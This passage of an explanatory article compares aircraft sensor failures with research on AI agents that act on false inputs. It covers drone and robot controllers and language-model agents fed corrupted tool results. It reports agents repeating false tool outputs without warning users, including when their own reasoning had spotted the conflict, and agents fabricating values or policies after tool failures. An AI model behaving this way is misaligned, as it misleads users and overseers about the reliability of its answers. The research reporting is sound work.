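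Counting each sensor separately is misleading when one cause can affect several of them. To correct three false pitot probes under the n > 2f rule, an aircraft would need at least seven airspeed values. But if ice is likely to block all the probes together, designers can treat them as a single source and require two more sources that ice does not affect. The rule then applies to sources instead of sensors, so for any two states, more than 2f sources must give readings that differ between them.

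These sources have to be independent. On the Superjet, an estimate of the angle of attack from weight and airspeed would not have been independent of the vanes, because their misalignment also distorted the airspeed reading.

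## AI agents acting on false inputs

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses the actions. The model may be a small neural network that flies a drone or a large language model that searches the web and runs code. Researchers have recently measured how both kinds of agent respond to deliberately false inputs, using drones, robot arms and computer tasks rather than airliners.

### Learned controllers with noisy or misaligned sensors

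In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) simulated a four-rotor drone that had to keep a target in the centre of its camera image. They trained policies by reinforcement learning and tuned two classical controllers for this task. They then added random noise to the target's measured position and distance, without retraining or retuning anything. The position noise had a standard deviation of a fifth of the image's size.

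| Controller | Reward, clean inputs and still target | Reward lost to visual noise | Flights completed under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, full difficulty from the start | 89.4 | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| Learned, targets gradually made harder | 87.4 | 25.4% | 97.2% |
| Classical, position only | 99.4 | 36.6% | 86.7% |
| Classical, position and distance | 102.1 | 39.1% | 85.1% |

The learned policies' performance fell less than the classical controllers', but it also started lower. If the percentages apply to the rewards in the table, the learned policies ended with about 65 points and the classical controllers with 62 or 63. The learned policies had a clearer advantage in the number of flights completed.

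When the drone lost sight of the target at random in a fifth of all time steps, no controller's reward changed by more than about 2 per cent. A 20 per cent change in the camera's focal length reduced the reward by at most 1.2 per cent. This calibration error is mild because it only scales the target's distance from the centre of the image, so it disappears once the target is centred. A constant offset like the one in Lion Air's sensor would persist, and the drone would settle with the target off-centre.

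A learned controller can also look robust because the controller it was compared with was badly tuned. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), a classical controller with settings from a 27-gram drone crashed in every windy trial on a drone thirty times heavier, while another, tuned on the heavier drone, never crashed in the wind. Jamwal and Chebrolu did tune their classical controllers for the task, but only with clean inputs and a still target.

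Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, studied a fault in an actuator, not a sensor. They trained a drone policy with up to 50 per cent of one rotor's thrust missing, then tested it on 100 random courses at each level of loss. It succeeded on more than 96 per cent of courses at losses up to 45 per cent, but on only 31 per cent at a loss of 60 per cent. At that same loss, an adaptive policy, which estimated the fault from the drone's response to recent commands, succeeded on over 70 per cent. This method needs accurate measurements of the response, so a faulty sensor could make a healthy rotor look weak.

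*REFLEX* (2026) describes a learned policy that steadies a drone after a collision. Hard collisions corrupt the drone's estimates of its position and velocity, so the policy does not receive them as inputs. It does not receive heading or altitude either. Errors in these four values therefore cannot mislead the policy, but this approach works only if the remaining sensors are enough for the task.

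### A frozen camera did more harm than a dark one

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The arm had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. In simulation, the researchers either blacked out one camera or froze its image at the start of the task.

The models completed 29 and 52 per cent of tasks with the scene camera dark, but only 6 to 9 per cent with it frozen. They did worse when the wrist camera was affected, completing 12 to 13 per cent of tasks with it dark and at most 4 per cent with it frozen.

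A frozen image does little harm at first because it is still nearly correct. During the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist camera, the robot arm moved in almost the same direction as it would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, its direction was almost unrelated to the correct one. The frozen vanes on the two Airbuses also did little harm at first and more later. A frozen image can also cause more violent movement than a dark one. In one set of tests, a model exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82 per cent of runs when the wrist camera was frozen, compared with 3 per cent when it was dark.

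The arm also had sensors that measured its own position. When the wrist camera was dark, these readings raised one model's success rate from zero to 21 per cent. When the camera was frozen on an old image, success stayed near zero with or without them. The position readings were correct, but the policy did not use them well enough to overcome the outdated image.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded ten times with working cameras, nine times with the scene camera dark and five times with it frozen. It failed every time the wrist camera was dark or frozen. The real arm did not consistently show the extreme joint positions seen in simulation.

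A camera that has moved resembles a misaligned vane. Its image is sharp and current, but the model locates objects incorrectly. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) cites earlier results in which a change of viewpoint cut the success rate of the robot model OpenVLA from 76.5 to 1.1 per cent. Sensor noise cut it to 19.3 per cent.

The effect of a false input also depends on how heavily the policy relies on it. In tests of another robot model, *PredVLA* (2026), researchers replaced part of the robot's observations with those from an unrelated run. Replacing half of the visual observations lowered the success rate by less than 5 percentage points on each of three sets of tasks. Replacing a quarter of the readings of the robot's own position lowered it by 4 points on one set and 50 on another.

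### Language models often accept plausible false results

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft in a simulated cockpit. The models read instruments and set switches while a pilot flew, and they had to work without the aircraft's handbook. GPT-5.6-sol did best, completing 72.6 per cent of its runs without breaking a safety rule. In two thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical results, such as restarting an engine, but left other required steps undone. These scores measure how well a model carries out a procedure, which is a different skill from recognising a false instrument reading.

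Language-model agents get most of their information from tools, which are programs they call to search, calculate or act. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes 1,920 trials in which six models did tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Some of these calls returned an error message, and others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20 to 60 per cent off.

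The models reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials in which the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 per cent of those in which it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked. If false alarms were equally common in the wrong-value trials, the models recognised only about 44 per cent of the wrong values.

The Lion Air aircraft had both kinds of fault within a few days. The computers could detect the fault in its original sensor, but they accepted the false reading from the replacement.

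Kraishan told one pair of models to check every result, but this did not improve their detection of problems. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering noticed problems 9 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. All six models were fairly small or old, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may do better.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by planting plausible errors in web search results, in the output of code and in summaries written by a second language model. On average, the models repeated the false content in 68 per cent of cases for search, 40 per cent for summaries and 36 per cent for code.

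Four leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, repeated about half of the false search results. Many of the planted answers were out of date, such as the name of a former German chancellor, and trusting a search over memory is often sensible for facts that change. But the models also gave the false answer to 33 to 40 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without a search.

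Only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning to the user. Yet when two of the models accepted a false result from code, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and contained the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Similarly, on Lion Air 610, the displays showed that the two sides disagreed while MCAS kept acting on the false reading.

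A model can also rely too much on a tool that works correctly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, relied on a verification tool to check whether the reported locations were physically plausible, which the tool does not do.

When a tool returns nothing usable, requiring the model to write whether the retrieval succeeded or failed before it answers seems to work well. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) reports that this requirement cut the rate of dishonest answers, in which models invented a value or cited a made-up policy, from 14.1 per cent to 0.87 per cent. It probably would not help when the tool returns a plausible wrong value, because the model would report that the retrieval had succeeded.

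### Checking works if the second source is sound

Unlike MCAS, an AI agent can look for more evidence before it acts. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis for an answer. When the only record of the item was false and came from a tool, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test. In a version that announced the record in advance, it gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials. Labelling the record as unchecked did not help.

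In a separate test, the model could also call a tool that looked up the correct code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and always answered correctly, including in the 96 where the record was false, so a recent model can be very good at checking, at least on a simple task where the instructions invite it to check and the second source is reliable.

Checking one source against another is much less useful if the same error affects both. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks and altered what the tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, but left the original tables correct. These errors lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across three kinds of agent software.

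In a follow-up experiment, the agent got a second attempt. With clean new data, it found the correct answer in at least 47 of 48 trials, whether it started over or reviewed its earlier work. It never found the correct answer when the relevant data were still corrupted. The Superjet pilots were in a similar position when they compared two airspeeds that both came from misaligned sensors.

Agents looked for fresh evidence in 67 per cent of cases when a tool supplied outdated descriptions of the data, but in only 21 per cent when a tool changed the size of a total.

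Copies of one mistake can look like independent confirmation. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) describes tests in which small language models received notes that all supported the same outdated conclusion. Between 94 and 100 per cent of the models' wrong actions repeated the outdated value. Compared with no notes, 32 notes lowered one model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and smaller numbers lowered it by 4 to 6 points, although the additional notes contained no new evidence.

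*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in engineering. An agent may treat two reports as independent when both rely on the same faulty mesh, the grid that a simulation uses to represent an object.

Software can do some of the checking. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compared each result with the formats its tool could return. This caught 46 per cent of the corrupted content and raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. But Dubey found that this check cannot detect a wrong value that looks plausible, because that requires an outside reference. The range check in the Qantas 72 air data unit had the same weakness.

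### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Kraishan compares the agents with human operators, including pilots, who accept wrong output from automation because nothing in the way it is presented suggests an error. He adds that the mechanism may be different.

Other results make it unclear how much the models trust tools as such, and the effect of the source seems to depend on the task. In Bronder's last experiment, a false record in ordinary text misled Claude Opus 5 in all 60 trials, slightly more often than one from a tool. For calculations, however, Yang and colleagues found that six models accepted 40 per cent of false results when they ran the code themselves, but only 2 per cent when a user supplied the same output.

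*ChurnBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer business questions, argues that these agents usually fail because their data are out of date and rarely because they reason poorly. If so, they are much like the aircraft computers that responded correctly to false readings.

The results from Yang and colleagues count against applying this claim to agents in general. MCAS had no access to the correct angle of attack, so it could not have compared it with the false one. A language model that computes the correct value but reports the false one has made an error of judgement. A second source may not be enough, because the model also has to act on the disagreement between them.

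People who supervise an agent can be as unprepared as the crew of Air France 447. The crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but a user who gets a false answer without a warning has no signal to take over and may discover the error only after acting on the answer.

An agent also needs time to gather more evidence. In one of Tao and Yin's comparisons, a single attempt took 17 seconds on average and two took 36. The original MCAS took only nine seconds to make a full stabiliser movement. On Air Algérie 5017, the speed fell for more than five minutes, which would have been long enough for several checks.

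*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design for industrial plants in which a component without a language model monitors the sensors and alarms for faults. Language models then plan the recovery, and separate components simulate and validate the plan. The design doesn't depend on a language model to notice the fault, but false sensor data could still mislead the monitoring component.

MCAS followed fixed rules, so the same inputs always produced the same command. Language models are less predictable. In Kraishan's trials, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63 per cent of the time, even when no tool failed. GPT-5.6-sol completed 72.6 per cent of its cockpit runs, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle the same fault correctly next time.

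Correcting a trained model is less precise than rewriting a rule. Yang and colleagues trained three models to prefer answers that did not follow false search results. The model that improved most did so by 4.7 percentage points, but it became 1.7 points less accurate when the search results were correct.

Engineers also know much more about how aircraft sensors fail than about how an AI agent's inputs can be wrong. They can list the main faults of a vane, such as freezing, misalignment and damage, and estimate how often each occurs. Even so, Airbus did not fully consider the repeated spikes that caused the Qantas 72 dives. A web page or another agent's report can be wrong in far more ways, and each of these experiments covered only a few of them.

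### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asked applicants to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and to monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits for which they have shown that it works. The monitoring should cover the range of the inputs and how often different values occur. The system should alert its users when the inputs fall outside those limits. The paper is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications.

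The FAA's more general roadmap for AI safety, also from 2024, separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The FAA's ordinary safety rules apply to both. The roadmap favours starting with uses where a failure would do less harm.

EASA's request to monitor the distribution of inputs as well as their range matters for faults like the frozen vanes on XL Airways 888T. The vanes gave a normal value that was unusual only in combination with the aircraft's pitch, so a monitor that checks each input separately would accept it.
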